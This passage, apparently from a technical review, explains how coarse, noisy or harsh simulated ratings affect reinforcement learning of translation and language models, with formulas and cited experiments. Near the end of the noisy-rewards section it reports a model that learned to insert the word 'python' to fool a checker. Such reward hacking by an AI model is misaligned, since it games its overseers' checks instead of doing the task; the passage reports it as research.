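Adding half a star to every item's quality and subtracting it from every rater's bias would fit the ratings equally well. Li, Bampis and colleagues therefore require the biases to add up to zero. The fitted biases can be used to tell that one rater is harsher than another, but a pool in which everyone is harsh will appear to have no overall bias.

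The method works even if some raters don't see every image. On 22 datasets it fitted the data better than plain averages and two standard procedures for cleaning up ratings, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In one dataset, a software fault had shuffled four people's ratings. The model estimated very high inconsistency for all four, while the standard procedures rejected only three of them.

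To check the algorithm, Li, Bampis and colleagues estimated that dataset's parameters, generated artificial ratings from them, and ran the algorithm again on those ratings. It recovered the original parameters reasonably well. However, the artificial ratings were continuous, and the researchers warn that discrete ratings cause further problems.

One such problem is counting the rounding error twice. If the estimate of v comes from star ratings, it already includes that error, which has a variance of about 1/12 on a whole-number scale. An estimate of 0.7 then corresponds to √(0.49 − 0.083), or 0.64, before rounding. A simulation that adds noise of 0.7 and then rounds produces a scatter of about 0.76. The correction works for grades in the middle of the scale but not near the ends, where clipping also changes the scatter.

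When each person rates an image only once, the likelihood can grow without limit, because the estimated qualities can exactly match one rater's marks and reduce that rater's inconsistency, v, to zero. Good starting values usually keep the algorithm away from this solution, and a minimum value for v rules it out.

### How the two models differ

| | 2017 formulas combined | Image-quality model |
|---|---|---|
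| Severity | Bends the scale and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged | Shifts every score by the same amount |
| Size of the noise | Depends on the score | Depends on the rater |
| Numbers for each rater | One (ρ) | Two (b and v) |
| Noise from hard-to-rate outputs | Only if they get middling scores | None |

A bias of −0.5 on a five-grade scale lowers scores by 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a true score of 0.5, a power function with exponent ρ = 1.4 lowers the score by about the same amount. But at a true score of 0.9, the bias gives 0.78 and the power function gives 0.86. A researcher can choose between them by checking whether harsh raters still give excellent outputs nearly full marks, which would favor the power function.

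They also predict different scatter near the ends of the scale. The image-quality model has no rule that lowers the noise there, but clipping and rounding reduce the scatter. With v = 0.7 and no bias, the standard deviation of the grades is 0.76 for an image of true quality 3 and 0.51 for one of true quality 4.9, whose average grade drops to 4.7. At the equivalent average, the 2017 formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.21 before rounding. The 2017 lines came from people using a slider, so some of this difference may be due to the rating form.

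Neither model allows for outputs that are unusually hard to rate. An earlier version of the image-quality model, in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), adds another noise term that depends on the video's content, so the total variance is the rater's variance plus the content's. Li, Bampis and colleagues later removed this term to make the calculation faster and more stable. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulates difficulty that affects both people and machines, as well as disturbances that affect only one of them. The shared difficulty matters if the experimenter also wants to simulate an automatic judge, because a sentence that confuses readers may confuse the judge too.

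The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to keep the five steps above but give each rater a personal λ as well as a personal ρ.

### Fitting and checking a simulated rater

To fit all of this, a researcher needs:

- several ratings of each output, to measure the total scatter;
- rater identities and overlapping sets of outputs, to separate severity from noise;
- some outputs that the same person rates twice, to separate a person's inconsistency from lasting differences in taste.

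Many public datasets do not record who gave which rating. For such datasets, Uto estimates reliability from an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between essays with the variation between ratings of the same essay. This gives the total error, which is enough to set the overall amount of disagreement in a simulation but not to divide it between severity and noise.

Removing unreliable raters before fitting can do more harm than good. Saupe added five raters who clicked at random to each simulated study and tried seven methods for dealing with them. One standard method removes people whose ratings correlate weakly with the average. It was the most robust of the seven by the usual measure, because its estimates changed least when the random clickers were added. But those estimates were about twice as far from the true qualities as those of most other methods, and the method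 had also discarded many reliable raters. Saupe could detect these errors only because the true qualities were known in the simulation.

With suitable data, fitting and checking the five-step rater could go like this:

1. Set aside some ratings of each output, and all the ratings from some of the people.
2. From the remaining ratings, estimate the average human rating that goes with each metric score. Use this average as the true score.
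3. For each rater, find the ρ that best turns the other raters' average for each output into this rater's own ratings.
4. Measure the scatter that is left and choose λ to match it. If its pattern across scores differs from the 2017 lines, fit new ones.
5. Simulate a rating for every rating set aside, with the same raters and outputs. For the people set aside, draw a new ρ from the fitted range.
6. Repeat the simulation a few hundred times and compare the results with the real ratings.

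If a statistic from the real ratings falls outside the middle 95 per cent of its simulated values, the model is probably missing something. The most useful statistics to compare are below.

| Compare | A mismatch suggests |
|---|---|
| Share of ratings at each grade | Wrong thresholds, or too much clipping |
| Scatter at each average score | Noise of the wrong size or shape |
| Spread of the raters' averages | Too much or too little difference in severity |
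| Gap between a person's two ratings of one output | Wrong amount of personal inconsistency |
| Krippendorff's α | Wrong amount of disagreement relative to the differences between outputs |

Step 1 matters because a model can fit the ratings used to build it and still predict new ones badly. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* uses a separate panel of crowd workers as the standard for judging whether comments contain personal attacks. Comparing results with such a panel can show whether they carry over to other raters of the same kind, but not whether all these raters share a bias.

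Saupe and colleagues tested models of grade frequencies with the G-test, which compares the number of ratings at each grade with the number a model predicts. At the 5 per cent level, a correct model should fail for about 5 per cent of images. One model used a normal distribution with a separate centre and spread for each image, cut into grades at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. It failed for 7.3 per cent of the KonIQ-10k images and 4.3 per cent of the videos in a laboratory study. A bounded alternative, the logit-logistic distribution, failed for 3.2 per cent and 3.0 per cent respectively. A simulated rater that takes its scatter from one fitted line for all outputs has far fewer parameters and will probably fail more often.

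Two numbers per image also predicted new ratings slightly better than the raw grade frequencies did. With 20 ratings of an image, the improvement was about the same as collecting two more ratings would give.

On a star scale, the average score limits how small the standard deviation of the ratings can be. An average of exactly 3 is possible with no disagreement. An average of 3.5 requires some people to give different grades, and the smallest possible standard deviation is 0.5, when half give a 3 and half give a 4. In a plot of standard deviation against average score, the lower edge therefore rises and falls between whole numbers even if raters are equally consistent everywhere.

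Matching α is not enough, because α does not depend on who gave each rating. For translations like the headline, the previous section's noise-free mix of harsh and lenient raters would have the same α as a pool with only the fitted noise, but the raters' averages would be spread differently. If each person rated the same 50 such translations, the averages in the noisy pool would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, while in the mixed pool half would be near 0.14 and half near 0.62.

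## What the distortions do to a system that learns from the ratings

Nguyen and colleagues built their simulated raters to find out how much a translation system could still learn from distorted ratings. They used transcripts of TED talks in German–English and Chinese–English. For each pair, they first trained a system on 186,000 or 190,000 sentences with reference translations. The system then translated about 165,000 sentences without references, each only once, and received one simulated rating per translation. They updated the system after every batch of 64 sentences, or about 2,600 times in all.

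The learning method, advantage actor-critic, trains two networks on the same distorted ratings. The actor translates, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities. The critic predicts the rating from the source sentence and the words translated so far. The advantage is the rating minus the critic's prediction. Training makes the actor's words more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative.

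Nguyen and colleagues ran every experiment five times and measured progress with two undistorted scores. The per-sentence score is the average sentence-BLEU, times 100, of the translations the system sampled while learning. The held-out score is BLEU over a whole test set of 7,400 or 9,100 other sentences, which the system translates by picking the most probable word at each step.

### Gains from undistorted ratings

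The table compares the results of one pass of training on undistorted ratings with those of one pass of ordinary training on the same sentences and their reference translations.

| | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sentence score before | 38.26 | 32.79 |
| Gain from ratings | 2.82 | 1.08 |
| Gain from references | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Held-out score before | 24.94 | 13.73 |
| Gain from ratings | 1.82 | 0.86 |
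| Gain from references | 1.48 | 1.18 |

The per-sentence gains are less impressive than they look. Nguyen and colleagues report in a footnote that the systems had already seen over 95 per cent of these sentences, with their references, in the first stage of training. The per-sentence score therefore mainly measures how well a system improves its translations of sentences it has already seen. This also helps explain why training on the references again added so little.

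The per-sentence score can also rise without any change in the system's most probable translations. A system that samples its words at random sometimes draws poor ones, and learning from ratings tends to concentrate probability on the good ones. The held-out score is free of this effect because it involves no random draws. The effect may have been large for systems that had made only one pass through the first stage of training. Learning from ratings raised the weak German–English system's per-sentence score by 7.07 but its held-out score by only 1.61, while learning from references raised the per-sentence score by 2.94 and the held-out score by 3.94.

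The held-out gains are smaller, but they are better evidence that ratings can improve a translation system. Four more passes over the same sentences raised the per-sentence gains to 6.73 and 4.56, though few users would rate translations of the same sentence five times.

### Gains from distorted ratings

Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with each distortion in turn: rounding to multiples of 1/g, noise of variance λσ², and severity s^ρ.

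| Distortion | Effect on the per-sentence gain |
|---|---|
| Rounding, g = 5 or more | None |
| Rounding, g below 5 | Shrinks steadily, but still at least a point at g = 1 |
| Noise, λ up to 0.2 | None |
| Noise, λ = 1 | About 30% lower for both language pairs |
| Noise, λ = 2 and 5 | Falls quickly, but the systems still improve |
| Severity, most values of ρ | At most 10% lower |
| Severity, ρ = 4 | Up to 35% lower (Chinese–English) |

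Lenient raters did no harm on Chinese–English and lowered the German–English gain by 7 per cent. The held-out scores followed a similar pattern, with clear losses only when the ratings were very coarse, very noisy or very harsh.

Two grades work surprisingly well. The Chinese–English system gained only 1.08 points from perfect ratings, so if the two-grade gain of "at least a point" applies to both language pairs, replacing every score with a thumbs up or down reduced that system's gain by at most 0.08 points.

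Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the distortions do not significantly reduce performance under realistic settings. For noise, this depends on which setting counts as realistic. Noise at λ = 0.2, which corresponds to the average of five crowd workers, was harmless, but noise at λ = 1, which matches a single worker, reduced the gain by almost a third. A website that gets one rating per translation should expect the larger loss, even if its users are as careful as the workers.

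### Why noise slows learning

A policy gradient method looks for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the average reward fastest. Let P(y) be the probability that the system produces translation y, and R(y) the reward for it. The average reward is the sum of P(y)R(y) over all possible translations, and its gradient is:

∇ Σ P(y)R(y) = Σ R(y)∇P(y) = Σ P(y)R(y)∇log P(y)

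The last step uses the fact that ∇P(y) = P(y)∇log P(y). The result is an average over the system's own translations, so a single sampled translation gives an estimate that is right on average:

R(y)∇log P(y)

This estimate varies a great deal. It also makes every sampled translation more probable, since ratings are never negative, and good translations win only because they get a bigger push. Researchers therefore subtract a baseline b, here the critic's prediction:

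(R(y) − b)∇log P(y)

Subtracting b, the critic's predicted rating, from the actual rating leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all translations add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to zero. If the critic predicts 0.33 and the thunderstorm headline gets 0.38, the update is proportional to the difference, 0.05.

Now suppose that the rater adds an error ε that averages zero for every translation. Write h for ∇log P(y) and E for the average over translations and ratings. Then:

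E[(R + ε − b)h] = E[(R − b)h] + E[εh] = E[(R − b)h]

The term E[εh] vanishes because h is fixed once the system has chosen its translation, and the errors on that translation cancel over repeated ratings. Noise therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It does, however, increase the average squared size of the estimate:

E[(R + ε − b)²|h|²] = E[(R − b)²|h|²] + E[σ²|h|²]

Here σ² is the variance of the rater's error. The variance of the estimate is this average minus the squared length of the expected gradient. Noise doesn't affect the expected gradient, so the whole last term is extra variance. That term doesn't contain b, so no baseline can remove it. Even the best critic couldn't predict a random error before the rating arrived. More ratings of each translation or larger batches would reduce the noise.

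Suppose that a system's translations of one sentence have true scores around 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented value), and that the critic predicts their average perfectly. If h is equally large for good and bad translations, the distortions increase the average squared size as follows.

| Rating | Standard deviation of the error | Squared size relative to undistorted ratings |
|---|---|---|
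| Rounded, g = 5 | 0.058 | 1.3 times |
| Noise, λ = 0.2 | 0.11 | 2.2 times |
| Noise, λ = 1 | 0.24 | 6.9 times |
| Noise, λ = 5 | 0.54 | 31 times |

The order matches the experiment. If noise of 0.11 did no measurable harm, a rounding error about half that size should not either. One rater's noise at this score is about four times the rounding error on a six-grade scale, so a researcher who wants better feedback should usually add raters before adding grades.

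Rounding gives the same translation the same error every time, unlike random noise. A system that learns from rounded ratings therefore maximizes the average rounded rating rather than the average original score, a slightly different goal. With g = 5 the difference hardly matters. With g = 1 the system maximizes the share of translations that score at least 0.5, and it learns nothing from a sentence whose translations all score between 0.1 and 0.4, because they all round to 0.

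### How skew changes the goal

Severity also changes what the learner optimizes. If the ratings are s^ρ rather than s, the learner follows the gradient of the average of s^ρ, and more ratings only make it follow that gradient more accurately.

For a single sentence, the translation with the highest true score also has the highest s^ρ, so the distortion doesn't change which translation is best. But a system cannot choose the best translation of every sentence separately, because its general ways of translating help with some sentences and hurt with others. Suppose it can treat German idioms in two ways. Output A, a literal translation, always scores 0.4. Output B, a guess at an English idiom, scores 0.1 or 0.6 with equal odds, and the system cannot predict which.

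| Rater | Average for A | Average for B | Better rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.40 | 0.35 | A |
| Lenient, ρ = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.55 | A |
| Harsh, ρ = 2 | 0.16 | 0.185 | B |
| Two grades, g = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | B |

A has the higher average true score, but the harsh rater rewards B more, because squaring lowers 0.4 by proportionally more than it lowers 0.6. This happens for any ρ above about 1.57. A learner that follows these ratings will gamble on idioms, and its true scores will fall while its ratings rise. Mean-zero noise of any size would leave A with the higher expected rating, although the learner might need many more ratings to detect the difference.

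Skew probably did most of its harm by changing how much each sentence counted in training. When two true scores near s differ slightly, the difference between their ratings is about that difference times ρs^(ρ−1), the slope of the curve at s.

| True score | Slope at ρ = 0.25 | Slope at ρ = 2 | Slope at ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
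| 0.7 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 1.37 |

At ρ = 4, an improvement to a translation scoring 0.7 raises the rating about ten times as much as the same improvement to one scoring 0.33, the Chinese–English average. The system then learns mostly from sentences it already translates well. The German–English system started from a higher average, which may be why it lost less.

The low level of harsh ratings does no lasting harm, because the critic learns to expect low ratings.

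### How the optimiser can hide a uniform shrinkage

The slope at 0.38 and ρ = 4 is 0.22, so differences between typical German–English translations shrink to about a fifth of their true size. The systems still lost at most 35 per cent of their gain, although the shrinkage might suggest that learning would slow down about fivefold.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network, may explain this. Nguyen and colleagues used Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. If every reward and baseline shrinks to a fifth, so do the numerator and the denominator, and the step stays the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to prevent division by zero). Plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, would take steps a fifth as long.

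This explanation is an inference from Adam's formula that the experiment did not test. Repeating the harsh condition with plain gradient descent would test it. If the explanation is right, the harm that remained at ρ = 4 came from the uneven slope, which Adam cannot correct because it rescales updates for each parameter, not for each sentence.

Adam does not protect against noise in this way. Noise doesn't change the average gradient, but it raises the average squared gradient. In the example above, the squared size rose by a factor of 6.9 at λ = 1, so Adam's denominator would grow by a factor of about 2.6 and the useful part of each step would shrink by the same factor.

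### Training that compares outputs within a group

Many researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning now do without a critic. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model produces several outputs for the same prompt, typically 4 to 16, and a checker or judge scores them all. The advantage of output i is its standardised reward:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

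If one rater scores the whole group, any constant shift or stretch of the scale cancels out, as it does when a researcher standardises a rater's scores. But if a harsh rater scores one output and a lenient rater scores the next, the difference in severity stays in the rewards as noise.

The effect of a power curve doesn't cancel exactly, as the section on harsh and lenient raters showed, but it mostly cancels when the outputs have similar scores, because a short piece of a curve is almost straight. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also widens the small gaps that a harsh judge leaves between poor outputs. Very harsh ratings should therefore do less damage under GRPO than they did in 2017, though this too is an inference rather than an experimental result.

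Noise, by contrast, shrinks the expected advantages even when the errors average zero, because the group's standard deviation includes the noise. If the true scores in a large group have variance V and the rater's errors have variance W, the expected advantages are multiplied by about √(V/(V + W)), the square root of the reliability. With V = 0.01 and W = 0.059, as in the earlier example, they shrink by a factor of about 2.6, the same as under Adam. When all the outputs are equally good, V is zero and the advantages are entirely noise, but they are as large as usual.

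Coarse grades cause ties. With only two grades, the advantages depend on p, the share of outputs in the group that pass. *When Right Meets Wrong*, a 2026 paper on GRPO, derives an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a fail. If one of eight outputs passes, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

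| Chance that one output passes | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

Strict pass marks can make this extreme. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied several scoring formulas to the same 6,000 answers, which the model had produced in groups of six. A strict pass/fail formula passed only 21 answers and gave the other 99.65 per cent zero, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have given no signal. A linear formula gave 62 per cent of the answers a score above zero.

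*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes replacing the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every pass gets +1 and every fail gets −1. All groups then affect training, but a judge's severity no longer cancels out, so nearly every output would get −1 under a harsh judge.

Another objection to the group mean, from Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *CoRPO*, is that it can reinforce wrong answers. If four wrong answers get −2, −2, −2 and −1, their mean is −1.75, so training reinforces the last one. *CoRPO* keeps the baseline from falling below a minimum standard of correctness. This makes sense for mathematics, but translation has no such clear line between right and wrong, and the researcher usually wants to reinforce the least bad version.

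Random noise added after rounding can break ties, but unlike noise added before rounding, it cannot recover lost detail. *ReDit* (2025) proposes adding such noise to discrete rewards, on the grounds that abrupt jumps from 0 to 1 make training unstable. The noise may smooth training, but it is unrelated to quality, so in a group of eight outputs that all fail, it would favour some by chance.

### Recent experiments with noisy rewards

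Most recent experiments on noise use tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker marks each answer. Researchers corrupt the checker's marks during training and measure progress with uncorrupted marks, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

A corrupted pass/fail mark does not have errors that average zero, since a correct answer can only lose by a mistake and a wrong answer can only gain. Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability a and fails a correct one with probability b. A wrong answer then gets a on average, and a correct one gets 1 − b. The gap between them is:

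J = 1 − a − b

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that a model trained with GRPO improves when J is above zero, drifts when J is zero, and gets worse when J is below zero. In their idealised model of training, any J above zero eventually leads to the same accuracy, so noise in that range affects only the speed of learning. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs, the change from improving to getting worse occurred at J = 0, as predicted.

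Real training does not run indefinitely, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the final scores from that experiment. The model scored 20.8 with clean marks. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful fails and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes. With a fixed amount of training, a model therefore ends up worse when the marks contain errors, and the kind of error matters even when J is the same.

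The pattern of errors within a group matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained two models on 374 short programming problems with three tests each and evaluated them on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests passed. They reversed 10 per cent of the test results in four different ways.

| What each error reversed | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
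|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one output | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one output | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing the whole group's results turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA, or (1 − 2p)A, which keeps the sign of A when p is below one half. Errors on single outputs scramble the order within the group and lower performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Plesner and colleagues ran most of the conditions in the last three rows only once or twice, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

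Their most encouraging result is for errors that reverse a whole group. Averaged over two late evaluations, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean result with up to 20 per cent noise and lost 2.0 points at 30 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval included a loss of 2.9 points. This noise resembles a rater who sometimes uses the scale upside down for a whole batch. Ordinary human ratings vary from one output to the next, so the last two rows of the table are a better guide to their effect.

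Other results vary widely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.85 on a set of mathematics problems after clean training and 72.02 after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of questions. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30 per cent. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, though an unusual training set-up may explain part of that loss.

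Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that models learned almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They rechecked one such key and found that at least 16 per cent of its "wrong" answers were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on one standard test than the same model trained on correct answers, and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The gap grew from 1.5 points with a tenth of the answers wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong.

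The wrong answers came from the model itself, so it was likely to give them again, and the checker rewarded them every time. Errors that repeat like this do not average to zero for a given output, so they change the expected gradient. The human equivalent is a panel of raters who all make the same mistake. An answer key filled with random answers did even more damage, pushing the model's accuracy well below where it had started.

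Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors. They took 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Correcting the rewards works only if the researcher knows what the errors are like. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) injected wrongful passes at a rate of 0.1 and wrongful fails at 0.2. Two corrections based on these rates brought the models close to the results of clean training. One subtracts a and divides by J, which restores the correct average. But standardising within a group would cancel this, so the correction can help only if the training omits or changes that step. Zhu and Kang tested the other correction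 and four modified algorithms on data with half the answers wrong, and none did noticeably better than plain GRPO.

Rating errors do the most damage when a model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker passed any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its real success rate was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent after clean training. A model can't exploit the 2017 distortions in this way, because every simulated rating depends only on the true score and chance. The mild losses in the 2017 experiment are therefore poor evidence about raters who reward something else, such as a confident tone.

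### Recent experiments with coarse rewards

Experiments on the number of grades disagree more than those on noise. In one that closely matches the 2017 result, *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model to find items on a computer screen, using rewards with 2, 4, 6 or 8 levels. The training method compared each output with the average of the others in its group. The models' average scores on three benchmarks were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8, differences small enough to be chance.

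Finer rewards did better in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a model learned to draw a box around an object in a photograph. In some runs, the model received a continuous reward equal to the overlap between its box and the correct one. In others, it received only a pass or fail, with the pass mark at an overlap of 0.5 or 0.75. When the test required an overlap of 0.5, all the models succeeded about 78 per cent of the time. On stricter tests, the models with pass/fail rewards fell behind, and giving them more attempts per image didn't help. A pass/fail reward is the same for a barely acceptable box as for a nearly perfect one. However, the pass/fail models also used a different learning algorithm, which may explain part of the gap.

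Finer grades are less certain to help when the judge is a language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each answer on a list of criteria, either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reward was a weighted average of the marks. Training used GRPO, which compared eight answers at a time, and a stronger model graded the trained models.

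The 0–10 marks produced fewer ties than the true/false marks in all eight training settings, and fewer groups with identical rewards in seven. They led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time. Separating the results by judge is more informative, because the 0–10 marks did better in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge but only three of eight with the weaker one. Finer marks may help only when the judge can use them well. The experiment did not test a real thumbs-up scale, because each reward combined several criteria and so even the true/false marks gave more than two possible rewards.

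*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that models trained on continuous scores reached higher rewards sooner than models trained on whole grades. But the judge assigned these rewards during training, using a different scoring method for each group, so the higher rewards do not show that the answers were better.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for coarse rewards. A reward model is a network trained to predict how people would judge an output, and it usually gives continuous scores. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one such model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, yet Farah scored below Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year. With these scores, GRPO would train a system to prefer one correct answer over the other.

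Viswanathan and colleagues therefore group outputs whose scores are too close to tell apart, given the reward model's uncertainty, and give each group a whole-number reward. Unlike the boundaries between fixed grades, the boundaries between these groups depend on the outputs. Grouping discards small differences in score so that the system doesn't learn from meaningless ones, which is worthwhile when most small differences are errors. In the object-location task, by contrast, every difference in the reward was real, so coarse grades only removed information.

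They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two settings of a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, then tested it on three benchmarks. Grouped rewards did better than raw rewards by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and were never worse by that much. But each result came from only three runs, and one standard deviation is a lenient threshold. In one comparison, the average mathematics score was 51.6 with raw rewards and 33.4 with grouped ones. This difference did not count as worse because one of the three runs had failed almost completely, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3.

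## Simulated comparisons: the same three effects when raters choose between two outputs

Much of the feedback for language models is a choice between two answers to the same prompt rather than a grade for one answer. In an early example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). In some tasks, people found comparing clips easier than scoring them, and the choices were just as useful. Each choice typically took three to five seconds.

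An experimenter can simulate a choice by having a simulated rater grade both outputs and pick the one with the higher grade. Coarse grades, noise and severity all affect these choices differently than they affect ratings.

### Coarse grades become ties

Two outputs tie if they get the same grade. The five imaginary translations from earlier sections form ten pairs, of which two tie on a six-grade scale and six tie with thumbs up or down. If the form has no button for a tie, the rater has to guess, and half of those guesses will be wrong.

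Rounding is a poor model of ties because of the arbitrary jumps between grades described earlier. It is more realistic to call a tie whenever two scores differ by less than a threshold, as tie calibration does.

A learner can still use ties. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which trains the reward model to give both clips similar rewards. They discarded a pair only if the person could not compare the clips. Ties were fairly common in their simulated Atari experiments because neither clip had earned any points, but they report that ties remain informative if there are not too many.

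### Noise becomes reversed choices

A noisy rater sometimes picks the output with the lower true score, which is called a reversal here. Suppose two translations have true scores a and b, with a the higher, and the rater's errors on them are independent. The difference between the two ratings is normal, with mean a − b and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)². The rater reverses the choice when this difference is negative:

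reversal rate = Φ(−(a − b) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. The noise that Nguyen and colleagues fitted to crowd workers' ratings has a standard deviation of 0.268 at a score of 0.6 and 0.192 at a score of 0.3. The difference between the two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 0.330, so the gap of 0.3 is 0.91 standard deviations and the reversal rate is 18 per cent. For scores of 0.4 and 0.3, the gap is 0.31 standard deviations and the reversal rate is 38 per cent.

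Choices between outputs for the same prompt will often be the harder kind. In the previous section's example, the true scores for translations of one sentence had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A rater comparing random pairs of these translations would also be wrong about 38 per cent of the time.

These reversal rates may be too high for a real comparison, because one person judges both outputs. Part of the fitted scatter probably comes from harsh and lenient workers, and a person's harshness lowers both ratings. If half of the variance were shared in this way, that half would cancel out, and the two rates would fall to 10 and 33 per cent.

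More raters help, but votes use their judgements less efficiently than ratings do.

| Feedback | Errors, 0.6 against 0.3 | Errors, 0.4 against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice | 18% | 38% |
| Majority vote of five raters | 4% | 28% |
| Higher average rating from five raters | 2% | 24% |

A vote counts the same whether the rater thought one translation slightly better or far better, while an average of ratings reflects the size of each difference. This calculation leaves out how harsh or lenient each rater is. That would cancel in the votes, but it would not cancel in the ratings if different people rated the two translations.

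### Severity mostly disappears

The power function preserves the order of scores, so without noise it doesn't change any choices. The same is true if noise is added before severity, as long as the noisy scores stay within the scale. Severity can affect choices only if noise is added after it, as in the five-step rater described earlier.

A harsh rater does not necessarily make more reversals there. With ρ = 2, scores of 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.16 and 0.09, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.07, but the five-step rater also recalculates the noise at the lowered scores, where the noise is much smaller.

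| Rater | Size of noise | Reversals, 0.4 against 0.3 | Reversals, 0.6 against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skew | As fitted | 38% | 18% |
| Harsh, ρ = 2 | Recalculated | 28% | 13% |
| Harsh, ρ = 2 | Unchanged | 41% | 21% |
| Lenient, ρ = 0.5 | Recalculated | 41% | 25% |
| Lenient, ρ = 0.5 | Unchanged | 40% | 25% |

The harsh rater makes fewer mistakes with recalculated noise because the fitted noise is almost exactly 0.64 times the score for scores below 0.5. The reversal rate for two such scores therefore depends only on their ratio, and squaring the scores increases that ratio from 4/3 to 16/9. The lenient rater moves poor translations towards the middle of the scale, where the noise is greatest.

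Real harsh raters are probably no better than others at comparing poor translations. The noise shrinks for ratings near zero because they have little room to vary, but someone choosing between two outputs does not use a scale. For simulated comparisons, it is probably safer to leave severity out, or at least to add the noise before applying severity.

Severity still matters if a researcher turns different people's ratings into comparisons. If a harsh rater with ρ = 2 rates a translation scoring 0.6, and a lenient rater with ρ = 0.5 rates one scoring 0.3, their ratings are 0.36 and 0.55, so the worse translation wins even without noise.

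Comparisons remove the rater's severity, but they also remove information about the overall level of quality. If every output improved by the same amount, noiseless choices between them would not change.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its scale

Most simulated comparisons skip the two ratings and calculate the probability of each choice directly, with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

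P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. Each output's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference between the scores, and is 50 per cent when they are equal. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The formula is very sensitive to the units of the scores. With sentence-BLEU scores between 0 and 1, the simulated rater prefers a translation scoring 0.6 to one scoring 0.3 only 57 per cent of the time. It prefers a perfect translation to one scoring 0 only 73 per cent of the time, so its choices are nearly random. If the same scores run from 0 to 100, the first gap becomes 30 and the rater almost never makes a mistake.

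A rationality constant, β, corrects this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(a − b)))

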